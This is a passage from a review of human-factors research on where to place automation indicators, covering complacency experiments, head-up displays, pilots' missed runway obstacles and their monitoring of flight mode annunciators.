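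Extra glances did not bring a matching gain in detection. Over all six dials, the students caught 53% of the crossings in the best layout and 48% in the worst, though their looking differed much more. They caught only 16% on the slow dial in the middle of the worst layout, even though they looked at it about twice as often as at the slow dial in the corner. This was the lowest score for any of the 42 dials in the seven videos.

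The 16% is weak evidence by itself. The pointers moved differently in every video, and a slow pointer crosses its limit only a few times in 90 seconds. A press also counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, which is hard to judge when the pointer is moving slowly. Many real failures stay visible for much longer. But if only glances had been measured, the central position would have seemed a success for this dial.

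The students barely noticed the difference in effort that affected their behaviour, rating eye-movement effort at 6.9 in the best layout and 7.2 in the worst on a scale from 1 to 10. Asking operators whether an indicator is awkward to check may therefore not reveal that its position discourages them from checking it.

Eisma and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that placement changes where people look. But it did not involve automation, every dial mattered equally, and the students had nothing else to do. It therefore can't show whether a better position would get an indicator checked by a supervisor who is busy with another task and expects the machine to work.

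### Automated gauges in central vision

The experiments that established complacency always put the gauges that the automation monitored off to one side and the manual tasks in the middle. People may have missed failures simply because of this placement. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this explanation by putting the automated task in the centre.

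Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiment. The reliability of the automatic monitoring routine stayed at 87.5% for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions over two days, and the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes of the final session to simulate a complete breakdown.

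The group whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly, but the group whose automation had variable reliability did not. Singh and colleagues concluded that a central location cannot prevent monitoring failures caused by automation.

The experiment had only twelve participants, six in each group. Small experiments are most likely to go wrong by missing a real effect, but this one found a difference between its two groups, in the same direction as the 1993 experiment. The sample is too small to show precisely how large that difference is.

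A more serious limitation is that Singh and colleagues did not directly compare positions. Both groups had the automated task in the centre, so the results can only be compared with those of earlier experiments in which other people had the task at the side. Suppose that people with constant automation catch 35% of failures when the gauges are at the side and 50% when they are in the middle, while people with variable automation catch 80% in either place. Complacency would persist in the middle, as the study found, yet moving the gauges would have prevented almost a quarter of the misses under constant automation. The results therefore leave open the possibility that central placement helps, even though it does not eliminate complacency.

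The move may also have been short. When several tasks share one desktop screen, moving a gauge from the edge to the centre probably shifts it by only 10 or 15 degrees, which the eyes can cover without a head movement. The SEEV model predicts only a small improvement from such a move, so this experiment is a poor test of moving an indicator in from an overhead panel.

Singh and colleagues' result bears on Moray's objection that people who check less may be dividing their time sensibly. If the constant group had saved effort on the gauges in order to do better elsewhere, their other tasks should have benefited. Singh and colleagues found no evidence of such a trade-off, though twelve people are too few to rule one out.

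In another 1997 experiment, Duley and colleagues superimposed the automated monitoring task on the tracking task, so that the gauges were in central vision while people tracked, but complacency remained. This is harder to explain by distance than the result of Singh and colleagues, because steering the target also kept people's eyes near the gauges.

But superimposing displays can make both harder to use. In *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025) had students search a landscape for camouflaged soldiers and vehicles, or answer questions from a map that lay either over the landscape or beside it. Responses averaged 7.9 seconds with the map on top and 7.45 seconds with it at the side. With the overlay, students made more errors when searching the landscape but fewer on the map task. Transparent displays over a pilot's outside view carry the same risk.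 Some of the misses in a superimposed layout could therefore come from clutter, and a designer who superimposes an indicator on the main task may lose part of the benefit of moving it closer.

Neither 1997 experiment on complacency measured where people looked. Participants with constant automation may have ignored the gauges even when they were in the middle, or they may have looked at the gauges and not taken in what they showed. Superimposition makes the second explanation more plausible, but someone looking near a gauge is not necessarily reading it. An eye tracker would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

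The third study from that year, Hancock and Scallen's (1997) *The Performance and Workload Effects of Task Re-Location During Automation*, is often relevant to arguments about placement, but it tested closeness between displays with similar functions, not closeness to the pilot's main task. In a simulator, 11 qualified pilots did a tracking task, a system-monitoring task and a target-acquisition task. When automation took over the targets, the target display moved to a position near the system-monitoring display, far from it or in between.

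Automation helped the pilots track more accurately, respond faster, and respond to more of the targets. The position of the automated display did not produce the benefits that Hancock and Scallen had predicted. They still noted that only the near position improved both performance and workload, and they took this as support for grouping displays by function.

An improvement can reach statistical significance in one layout and just miss it in another even when the two layouts hardly differ. Showing that the near position is better requires comparing the positions directly, and the study did not confirm the predicted advantage. But 11 pilots are too few to establish that position makes no difference. If each pilot tried every layout, a standard test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a change of layout.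 The study also measured how well pilots did their tasks, not how often they checked the automation or whether they caught its failures.

### When a look does not lead to noticing

The simplified calculation for the invented indicator assumed that everyone who looks at a failed indicator sees the failure. Replacing that assumption takes one more number. Let p be the share of fixations that land on the indicator, q the chance that one of those fixations leads to noticing, and n the number of fixations before time runs out. If every fixation is independent, then:

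P(miss) = (1 − p × q)ⁿ

As before, there are 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. The indicator gets 3.2% of them in its original position and 18.9% after the move.

| Looks at the failed indicator that lead to noticing | Misses in the original position | Misses after the move |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 4% |
| Half | 78% | 23% |
| One in ten | 95% | 75% |

If only one look in ten leads the supervisor to notice a failure, the move cuts misses from about 95% to 75%, rather than from 61% to 4%, even though the supervisor looks at the indicator six times as often. Preventing misses in a fifth of failures may still be worthwhile if a missed failure is dangerous.

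The table also shows how much the two remedies depend on each other. If the designer changes only the indicator's appearance, so that half of all looks lead to noticing instead of one in ten, misses fall from 95% to 78%, about as much as with the move alone. Doing both brings them down to 23%. A designer who tried each change separately might reasonably decide that neither was worth much.

One in ten is a pessimistic figure for a clear message that people expect. The students in Li and colleagues' air traffic task failed to record only 2 or 3% of the text warnings they looked at. The figure could be far lower for a small change in a gauge that has read normally for hours, but there is no general value, because it depends on the display, the failure and what else the person is doing.

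The formula can overstate how much repeated looks help, because it treats each one as a fresh chance to notice the failure. Someone who already believes a gauge is fine may misread it the same way each time. If one person in ten notices the failure at the first look and the other nine never notice it, however often they look, moving the indicator cuts misses only from 96% to 90%.

### Which misses a move can prevent

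Moving an indicator closer to the main task can prevent misses that happen because looking takes too much effort. The best candidate is an indicator that supervisors consider important but have to turn their heads to read. Placing it within about 20 degrees of the main task removes the head movement, and the evidence on optional looks suggests that people will then check it more often. Because their eyes move less far, they also leave the main task unwatched for less time. Moving an indicator that is already on the main screen helps much less, and whatever it displaces from the centre will probably get fewer looks.

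Moving an indicator closer to the main task does little to change people's belief that the automation is working. In Singh and colleagues' study, all participants had the automated task in the same central position, and those whose automation varied in reliability monitored it well, so they could evidently read the gauges there. The groups differed in how their automation behaved, and perhaps in what it had led them to expect. The version of SEEV that multiplies expectancy by value leads to a similar conclusion.

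A better position also cannot reveal a failure that the indicator does not show. In a 2019 experiment with three automated displays, Foroughi and colleagues found that people overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives the supervisor something specific to check. When the automation misses a target, its output looks the same as when there is no target, so moving that output closer makes it easier to see but gives the supervisor no sign of the error.

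## Head-up displays and the events pilots miss

A head-up display (HUD) puts instrument symbols over the pilot's view through the windshield, which is about as close to the main task as an indicator can get. Pilots generally fly more accurately with a HUD, but in several simulator experiments they were slower to react to an aircraft blocking the runway, and some never saw it.

### What a HUD saves and what it adds

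In a HUD, a small screen produces the symbols, and a sheet of glass called the combiner reflects them toward the pilot's eyes while letting the outside view through. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, explains that the optics also make the light rays from the symbols parallel. Rays from distant objects are also parallel when they reach the eye, so the symbols appear as far away as the runway.

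A head-up display saves the pilot an eye movement and a change of focus. Long measured 24 degrees between the attitude indicator and the outside view in one training simulator, about the angle at which people start to turn their heads as well as their eyes. A conventional panel is about a metre away, so a pilot who looks up from it has to refocus for distance.

A HUD may save little time on any one look. *The Utility of Head-Up Displays* (Weintraub, Haines and Randle, 1984) timed decisions about airspeed, altitude and the condition of the runway. People decided 80 to 90 milliseconds faster with the display straight ahead and focused for distance, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, a pilot on approach checks the instruments many times, and each look down leaves less of the outside scene in view. A pilot looking through a HUD can still see the horizon tilt from the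 corner of the eye.

Pilots keep their heads up when they have the choice. In *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, eight Boeing 727 pilots each flew 31 simulated approaches in poor visibility. All but one stayed head-up and flew with the display after descending below the clouds.

HUD symbols clutter the pilot's view. They can hide part of the runway, and the pilot has to ignore one to read the other. HUDs also usually draw everything in a single colour (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*), so a warning that turns red on the panel has to flash or use some other marking on the HUD. Moving an automated indicator to the HUD therefore gives it a better position but usually means colour can't make it stand out.

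### Identical symbols in two places

In early comparisons, HUDs differed from instrument panels in more than position. The HUDs had computer-drawn symbols that appeared far away, while the panels had round dials within arm's reach. When pilots did better with the HUD, its position was only one possible reason.

Long kept the format and the focus the same by projecting identical symbols onto one large screen, either over the runway or 13 degrees below it. He tested 32 licensed pilots with 70 to 4,250 hours of flying. Each flew 36 simulated approaches through cloud, half with the symbols head-up. The cloud base varied, so the pilots did not know when the runway would appear, or whether it would appear before they had to decide about landing.

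Half of the pilots had conformal symbology, symbols that line up with outside objects and move with them. Their display included an outline of the runway, which lay over the real runway when the symbols were head-up. The other pilots had a pair of needles that showed how far the aircraft was from the correct path but did not line up with anything outside.

Inside the cloud, pilots kept closer to the correct path when the symbols were head-up, whether they had the runway outline or the needles. After they came out of the cloud, the head-up position helped only those with the runway outline. Both displays gave airspeed as a plain number, and with the outside scene in view, pilots held their airspeed less accurately when that number was head-up.

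Long explains these results with three effects. Head-up symbols always shorten the scan between the instruments and the outside view. They also clutter the outside scene, but only when it is visible. A runway outline avoids most of the harm from clutter because the pilot sees the outline and the runway as a single object. The account fits the data well, but Long worked out part of it after seeing the results, since he had originally predicted that pilots would hold their airspeed better with the head-up display.

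The experiment also tested a proposal to move HUD-style symbols down to the panel while keeping their distant focus, in the hope of getting the benefits without the clutter. In cloud, Long's pilots flew less accurately when the symbols were lower but otherwise identical. Position therefore accounts for a good part of the HUD's advantage in keeping to a path.

### The airliner on the runway

Concern about missed events goes back to *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980). Eight airline pilots each flew 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments in a Boeing 727 simulator. They kept to the flight path better with the HUD, but when an aircraft unexpectedly blocked the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots using the HUD never saw the aircraft. At a landing speed of 130 knots,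 an aircraft covers about 160 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

These averages come from very few trials. An experimenter pointed out the obstacle to two of the pilots, and Long reports that only four valid trials with the HUD and two without it remained. Pilots with conventional instruments also had more reason to look outside. Late in the approach, they got their best guidance from the runway itself, so they were more likely to be watching the place where the obstacle appeared. For pilots with the HUD, the display was the most accurate source of guidance at that stage.

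In 1991 Larish and Wickens repeated the comparison with the same instruments on two screens 24 degrees apart, both focused for distance. With the instruments head-up, participants responded faster to a master warning light but more slowly to an unexpected wind shear warning and to an aircraft on the runway. Larish and Wickens suggested that a HUD makes expected events easier to detect and unexpected ones harder. In a 1993 follow-up with a more realistic outside view, people took an average of 22.47 seconds to respond to the runway obstacle head-up and 16.25 seconds head-down, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Long thinks the obstacle was hard to make out, which would explain why responses were so slow and varied so widely.

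Long made the obstacle in his own experiment easier to see. On each pilot's last approach, a large airliner taxied onto the runway in good visibility, and he timed how long the pilot took to start a go-around (climbing away instead of landing). He left out seven of the 32 pilots. One had taken part in an earlier study and wasn't surprised, and six said they had waited to see whether the airliner would take off in time. The other 25 responded significantly more slowly with the symbols head-up. Wickens, who supervised the work, published it with Long in 1995.

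This is better evidence than the 1980 experiment because the two displays were identical and the sample was larger. However, each pilot still gave only one response, and exclusions left 11 of the 16 pilots with conformal symbols, compared with 14 of the 16 with needles.

Long suggests that conformal symbols reduced the delay. The head-up delay was close to statistically significant for pilots with the needles (p = .06) and far from significant for those with the runway outline (p = .47). But when he directly tested whether the delay depended on the type of symbol, he found no reliable difference (p = .27), so designers can't conclude that conformal symbols protect pilots from missing an obstacle.

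All 16 pilots with conformal symbols preferred to see them head-up, as did 11 of the 16 with needles, so pilots' preferences would not have revealed the problem.

A test in a real aircraft gave the opposite result. Richard Newman of Crew Systems told Long about approaches in a Beechcraft King Air, a small twin-engine aircraft, in which only the left-seat pilot had a HUD. The left-seat pilots noticed obstacles on the runway sooner than the pilots beside them. The details were proprietary, and the two pilots may have had different duties, so the advantage may not have come from the HUD. Still, the test raises a fair doubt about the simulators, because glowing symbols are probably easier to tell apart from a real landscape than from a computer-drawn one, which could make it easier to attend to the landscape.

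### When the guidance is wrong

Fischer and Long also tested an event much closer to an automation failure than a blocked runway is. On some approaches, the landing guidance led the pilots to one side of the runway, an error they could discover only by comparing the symbols with the real runway once it came into view.

Seven of the eight pilots in the 1980 experiment reported that once they saw the runway, they stopped using the HUD and steered by the outside view. In Long's experiment, the guidance was 200 feet off to one side on 12 of the 36 approaches. On those approaches, pilots who had the conformal symbols head-up would have seen a drawn runway beside the real one, which seems about as clear a sign of an error as a display could give. But Long found no reliable difference in how quickly pilots corrected their course between the two display positions or the two types of symbol.

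The measure was noisy, partly because pilots had different ways of getting back to the centreline, so Long could have missed a moderate advantage. He had also told the pilots that the guidance might be wrong, and it was wrong on a third of the approaches, so they had good reason to keep checking it. The experiment can't show how soon a pilot would catch the first guidance error in years of reliable service.

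### Pooling the experiments

Experiments on surprise are small because each pilot can give only one first reaction. In *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000) combined all the studies they could find that compared head-up and head-down displays of equivalent information. Pilots did better with the head-up display (HUD) on most tasks. The exceptions were keeping to a path in cruise flight and detecting events on final approach, where the HUD impaired detection only of entirely unexpected events. The analysis also found an advantage for conformal symbols.

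To test N-SEEV, Wickens and colleagues (2009) instead pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the panel. They added up the events pilots noticed and missed in each condition, so larger studies counted for more. If pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the combined miss rate would be 31 of 55. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a companion paper by Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), reports that the HUD analysis used six studies.

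| Type of event | Missed with a HUD | Missed without a HUD | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 39% | 31% | Yes |
| Outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% | Yes |
| On the cockpit panel | 46% | 51% | No |
| First surprise for the pilot | 37% | 48% | No |
| Later surprises | 40% | 28% | Yes |

Pilots missed nine more of every hundred outside events when they used a HUD, which agrees with the runway experiments. None of the events appeared on the HUD itself, so the analysis shows what pilots miss elsewhere while using one, but not whether they would catch an automation failure displayed on it.

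The 2009 data seem to contradict Fadden and colleagues, whose earlier analysis suggests that head-up displays should put pilots at the greatest disadvantage during a first surprise. Pilots in the 2009 data did better with head-up displays during the first surprise and worse during later ones.

Wickens and colleagues suspect that another display caused the reversal. Several of the studies without a HUD gave pilots a highway-in-the-sky display, which shows the planned route as a path through the air. The display was on the panel in these studies, and it tends to keep pilots' attention inside the cockpit. None of the HUD studies included one. Pilots with a highway display missed 55% of first surprises outside the aircraft, compared with 33% for pilots without one.

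If 33% is closer to the share of events pilots would miss with neither display, the 37% missed with a HUD is no improvement. The comparison is loose, because the 33% covers only outside events and probably includes some flights with a HUD. It suggests that the highway displays could account for the whole reversal, but it doesn't show that HUDs make pilots miss many more first surprises.

The same confound can't explain why pilots with a HUD missed more of the later surprises. Highway displays add misses to the flights without a HUD, so they would hide a disadvantage of the HUD. The HUD flights may have differed from the others in further ways, though, since they came partly from different studies.

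The two analyses may also disagree less than they seem to. In the 2009 data, pilots had not been trained for or warned about even the later surprises, so some of these might have counted as entirely unexpected in the 2000 analysis. The 2000 analysis is the better guide to whether a HUD works better than a panel showing the same information, because it included only studies that made that comparison.

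Many of the pooled studies tested pilots flying alone. Hooey and colleagues suggest that airlines could require one pilot to watch the outside view while the other uses the HUD. But a second pilot can't help much if both are reading their HUDs.

### What the model leaves out

Wickens and colleagues used the pooled miss rates to test N-SEEV on three comparisons: outside events versus cockpit events, first surprises versus later ones, and flights with versus without a highway display. Across these six conditions, predicted and observed miss rates correlated at .73. Every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

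A correlation of .73 is respectable for a model built on other data, but with only six conditions, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten. The conditions also overlap, since the rate for later surprises outside the aircraft is used in two of the comparisons.

The model was least accurate in predicting the effect of surprise. The observed gap between first and later surprises was about 2.7 times the predicted gap. Highway displays may have inflated the observed gap. Wickens and colleagues also suggest that a first failure may be a different kind of event from later ones, because after it the pilot knows that such a failure can happen. If so, a model that only lowers expectancy slightly will underestimate how often people miss the first failure of a reliable machine.

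None of the six conditions tested the effect of a HUD. Most of the simulator evidence suggests that pilots miss more obstacles with a HUD. N-SEEV would tend to predict the opposite, because it treats looking as noticing and a HUD keeps the eyes near the runway. The extra misses probably come from something that happens after pilots look in the right place.

### Alerts left on the panel

Pilots who keep their heads up to use a HUD may check the instruments left on the panel less often. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 12 experienced captains in an Airbus A320 simulator. Each captain handled an engine fire, a landing gear fault and a wind shear warning, once with a HUD and once with the ordinary displays.

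With the HUD, the captains took 3.98 seconds to respond to the engine fire, compared with 3.57 seconds without it. For the landing gear fault, they took 5.42 seconds instead of 4.69. The HUD made no reliable difference to how quickly they responded to the wind shear warning, which it could show directly. The captains also flew more precisely with the HUD. During the single-engine approach, they strayed from the correct glide angle by 1.22 degrees on average, compared with 1.89 degrees without it.

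All the captains flew with the ordinary displays in the morning and with the HUD in the afternoon. By then they had practised the scenarios, which should have made them faster, but they may also have been tired. The experiment can't separate these effects from that of the HUD. Delays of less than a second are much less serious than misses, and the pooled data showed no reliable disadvantage of the HUD for events on the panel. Still, the pattern is plausible, since the captains were slower to respond to the two alerts that required them to look down.

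A HUD has little room for automated indicators. If the designer uses it for flight guidance and leaves the automation's fault messages on the displays below, pilots may fly better but take longer to find out what has failed.

### Objects, clutter and eye movements

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why pilots miss things in front of them. According to the object account, people attend to one object or group of objects at a time. The symbols on a HUD share a colour and stay still while the world moves behind them, so the pilot sees them as one group and the world as another. A pilot who is attending to the symbols is therefore not attending to the runway, even though the two overlap.

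The clutter account is simpler. Symbols near or on top of an obstacle make it harder to see, just as scribbles make a word harder to read.

A third possibility is that overlapping displays remove a reminder to look outside. Pilots with instruments on the panel know they can't see outside while looking down, so they make a habit of looking up. With a HUD, pilots seem to be looking at everything already and may not realise that their attention has stayed on the symbols.

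McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested the object account with 20 students, who watched a simulated runway with a HUD over it. A three-letter cue, on either the HUD or the runway, told them which to search for a target shape. When the target was on the runway, they responded 148 milliseconds more slowly if the cue had been on the HUD than if it had also been on the runway. When the target was on the HUD, a cue on the runway slowed them by 63 milliseconds. The distances between the shapes were about the same in each case, so the delay seems to come from switching between the HUD group and the runway group.

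The students could also ignore the group they weren't using. If the cue and the target were both on the HUD, a conflicting shape on the runway had almost no effect on their speed, and vice versa. This could explain how a pilot might look straight at an airliner and not react. But the delay from switching between groups was only about a seventh of a second, while the runway experiments found delays of several seconds. McCann and colleagues argue that the delay would be longer in flight, where pilots don't know when they will need to switch. That seems likely, but their experiment did not test it.

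Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, showed that shared movement alone can make people group display elements into one object and attend to them together. This suggests that making head-up display symbols move with the outside world could help pilots notice events there.

### Symbols that belong to the scene

Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997) tried that remedy in *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*. Scene-linked symbols look like part of the landscape and move with it. They can outline real objects, such as a runway, or add virtual ones, such as a billboard beside the runway that shows the aircraft's position relative to the landing path.

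Fourteen men flew a simple simulation in which they had to stay at 100 feet and follow a winding line of pyramids on the ground. On some runs they had no altitude display. On others, their altitude appeared either at a fixed place on the screen or on gauges and numbers set along the path (a scene-linked display). Every version of the display helped them hold their altitude. They followed the path slightly worse with the fixed display than with none (p = .055), but better with the scene-linked display than with none.

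This is hard to explain by clutter alone, because the scene-linked symbols lay right on the path and still did no harm. It fits the object account, in which the symbols and path had become one group. People may instead have looked along the path to read their altitude, which made it hard to miss where the path went. Eye-movement recordings might have distinguished the two explanations, but Shelden and colleagues did not make any.

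Their second experiment, with 30 men, is consistent with both explanations. Gauges along the path improved path-following only when they showed altitude. Gauges whose needle was fixed or showed compass heading made no reliable difference. People evidently had to use the gauges to benefit from them, but using a gauge involves both attending to it and looking at it.

A conformal symbol does not always have this effect. *Conformal Flight Path Symbology for Head-Up Displays* (1998), a doctoral thesis, found that a tunnel drawn in the sky spread pilots' attention more widely across the view than partly conformal landing symbols did. But it found little evidence that symbols placed in the air helped pilots divide attention between the display and the distant scene. Symbols tied to the ground looked more promising.

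Scene-linking is limited for automated indicators because the autopilot's current mode, unlike a runway outline, has no natural place in the outside world. A designer could write the mode on a virtual billboard beside the runway so that it moved with the outside scene. But the billboard would disappear whenever the runway was out of view, and an autopilot can change modes at any stage of a flight.

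### Moving the symbols a few degrees away

Another remedy is to keep the symbol on the head-up display but away from the part of the scene the pilot needs to watch. *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, Dowell and Hooey, 2001) tested 32 young men who were not pilots on a similar flying task. A small numeric altitude readout appeared directly over the path, about 8 degrees above it, or about 15 degrees away in an upper or lower corner. On some runs there was no readout.

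The number helped people hold their altitude about equally well in every position. Their average altitude error was 21 feet with the number over the path and 22 feet with it 8 degrees above. People followed the path worst when the number was directly over it. In the other three positions, they followed it at least as well as with no number.

An earlier experiment had found the same 8-degree pattern, but its more distant symbols always appeared against a plain sky. Foyle and colleagues matched the brightness of ground and sky and placed one of the distant numbers over the ground, and the pattern remained. It also made no difference whether the symbols contrasted strongly or moderately with the background. The number was only about one degree wide, too small to hide much of the path. These results make simple masking an unlikely explanation, at least for this task.

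The object account doesn't fully explain them either. A number 8 degrees from the path still doesn't move with the world, so people should still see it as a separate object. Foyle and colleagues suggest that having to move their eyes may remind people that they are looking at only one of the two, but the experiment did not test this directly.

The evidence that putting the number in the centre worsens path-following is also weaker than it appears from the study's summary. Path-following was clearly worse with the number in the centre than with it elsewhere, but it was worse than with no number at all only at p = .08 on an ordinary two-sided test.

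These results suggest that a short eye movement may be worth the effort, although in the SEEV model less effort is always better for checking. At 8 to 15 degrees, people can read a symbol without turning their heads, and they seem less likely to neglect the scene behind it. Long's head-down symbols were 13 degrees from the runway, within this range, and his pilots responded to the airliner sooner with the symbols there. Because he compared a HUD with symbols only a short glance away, the result could be different for a typical panel 24 degrees down.

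The evidence for both remedies, scene-linked and separated symbols, comes from experiments on following a path. These experiments did not include the harder test of noticing an unexpected obstacle, and noticing a one-time event is a different skill from steady tracking.

### Aiming with a helmet display

A helmet-mounted display moves with the pilot's head, so the symbols stay in view wherever the pilot looks. Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, studied what happens when pilots also use the display for aiming. Eighteen Dutch military pilots used a projected horizon line to keep a simulated aircraft level in cloud while turning their heads to keep a moving target inside a circle. The circle was either 30 degrees wide, so they hardly ever lost the target, or 1.5 degrees wide, as it would be for aiming a weapon.

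Partway through each run, the aircraft began a sustained roll to one side, at a rate that a pilot in a real aircraft would barely feel. Before correcting it, the pilots let the roll reach an average of 11.4 degrees with no aiming task, 14.3 degrees with the large circle and 17.9 degrees with the small one. The large-circle average was not reliably different from either of the others. The share of pilots who moved the stick the wrong way at least once during this phase was 33% with no aiming task, 61% with the large circle and 78% with the small one.

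On half of the runs, the researchers added about 54 distracting symbols that resembled the target. The pilots found them irritating but performed no worse, which is further evidence that clutter is not the main problem. But the target moved differently from everything else, so it may have been easy to follow. An obstacle that stays still behind the symbols would not stand out in this way.

Van der Burg and colleagues interpret the results as attentional tunneling, in which a person stays with one display or task so long that they neglect other important events. Ordinary interference between two tasks could produce the same results. Both tasks used symbols on the same simulated helmet display, so the experiment doesn't show that a helmet display is worse than a panel. Turning the head one way while moving the stick the other way may also have confused the pilots about which way to correct.

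The result is still relevant to where to put an indicator. The horizon line stretched across the whole outside view, so it was always in front of the pilots. Although an indicator could hardly be better placed, the pilots responded later when aiming demanded more of their attention.

### Automation status on car windshields

Designers of partly automated cars are now working on similar displays. In conditional automation, the car drives itself and the driver can do something else, but must take over when the system reaches its limits. Drivers have to look away from the road to read the dashboard, so researchers have been testing ways to put its information on the windshield.

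*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested 215 people in a driving simulator, where they watched videos while a head-up display conveyed how uncertain the automation was about the current situation. One group had a bar near the video that showed the level of uncertainty. For another, the video stopped whenever the situation became uncertain. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

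The interruptions led drivers to start alternating between watching the video and monitoring the drive. An interruption makes the status easier to see, but it also takes away what the driver was watching. In this respect it resembles the part of the 1993 complacency experiment in which people had no other tasks. The interruptions came when the automation registered uncertainty, so they can't prompt a driver to catch a failure that the automation hasn't detected.

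More recent studies mostly compare one windshield format with another. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) compared three ways of showing automation information on a HUD, using eye tracking and tests of situation awareness, meaning how well drivers understand their surroundings. The young drivers in the simulator did better with the augmented-reality version. This comparison can help designers choose a format, but because all three displays were on the HUD, it can't show whether the windshield is a better place than the dashboard.

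*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, an eye-tracking study from 2026, focuses on the moment when the driver has to take control. Its display highlights the vehicle ahead in orange and draws the suggested path on the road in blue-green. The researchers compared still graphics with moving ones, including a warning icon that pulsed twice a second. They also compared showing all the information at once with showing it in stages. Because a takeover request prompts the driver to look, experiments of this kind can't measure how often drivers would check the automation's status on their own.

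## Showing automation status beside the data it controls

An instrument panel could show the autopilot's mode beside the speed, altitude or heading that the autopilot is controlling. Airliners usually show the mode as a text label in a separate strip instead. Pilots often don't look at the label when it changes, and many who do look take no action when the mode is wrong.

### Reading a mode label

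The flight mode annunciator is a row of short text labels along the top of the primary flight display, the screen that shows a pilot the aircraft's attitude, airspeed, altitude and heading. On a Boeing 777, it has one column for the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, and others for the autopilot's control of roll and pitch. Another label shows whether the autopilot is engaged. When a mode changes, the display highlights the new label for ten seconds.

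The labels are on the same screen as the readings they concern, so checking one takes only a short extra eye movement. Working out what it means takes longer. Either the autothrottle or the autopilot can control a 777's airspeed, the first by changing thrust and the second by pitching the nose up or down. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, list what a pilot must do to find out which one is in control:

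1. Read the autothrottle label.
2. Decide whether that mode controls airspeed. In the mode labelled HOLD, for example, the autothrottle is engaged but does not control speed.
3. If the label is anything other than SPD, read the pitch label.
4. Decide whether the pitch mode controls airspeed.
5. Check that the autopilot is engaged.

After all this, the pilot still has to look at the airspeed to see whether it is right.

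In 2013 an Asiana Airlines 777 hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Li and colleagues attribute the accident partly to mode changes that the crew missed or misinterpreted. The crew also lost track of the falling airspeed, so a clearer mode display might not have been enough.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event.

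### What pilots miss on the annunciator

In an experiment published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens measured how pilots monitor these labels. They tested ten captains and ten first officers, all Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), each pilot flew a simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour, with an experimenter in the other seat, while an eye tracker recorded where the pilot looked.

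The pilots looked at the annunciator only 2.5% of the time, according to a later review for the Federal Aviation Administration, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024). Their glances at it averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same screen. A short glance may mean that the label is easy to read, or that the pilot relies on the speed and altitude readings and takes in little from the label.

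Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report that the pilots did not look at the new mode within 20 seconds for 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of the automatic changes they should have expected and 40% of the less expected ones. Pilots select modes on a separate panel. Aviation professionals in Sarter's focus groups said that pilots tend to watch that panel as they enter a target instead of checking that the primary flight display shows it.

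The experimenters also replaced a correct label with one that was wrong for that stage of the flight. They did this three times for each pilot and left the wrong label up for several minutes. Pilots looked at the wrong label in 31 cases, but a pilot said it was wrong only once.

A pilot's silence is weak evidence that they noticed nothing. Mumaw and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues in which six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator between Amsterdam and London. The crews called out only 146 of 521 mode changes. They made 114 of those calls before looking at the annunciator, so pilots can announce a change from memory or expectation. The false labels also had no effect on how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who noticed one could have seen that nothing else was wrong and carried on.

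In another event in the 2007 experiment, the autopilot went into a mode called VNAV ALT when pilots entered a new cruising altitude. In this mode, the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label and done nothing, and seven either had not looked or had no usable eye recording. Mumaw and Billman add in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

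Moving the same label closer to the altitude reading would probably not have helped those nine pilots much, because they either did not register the text or did not know what it meant for the descent.

Pilots do look at the annunciator when they expect it to matter. In results tabulated by Mumaw and colleagues, Airbus A320 crews spent 2% of their time looking at it during an approach with the autopilot on and 16% during a go-around, when the modes change in quick succession. The labels were in the same place both times, so expectancy and value seem to affect how often pilots check them much more than the short distance to them does.

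### Three ways to bring information together

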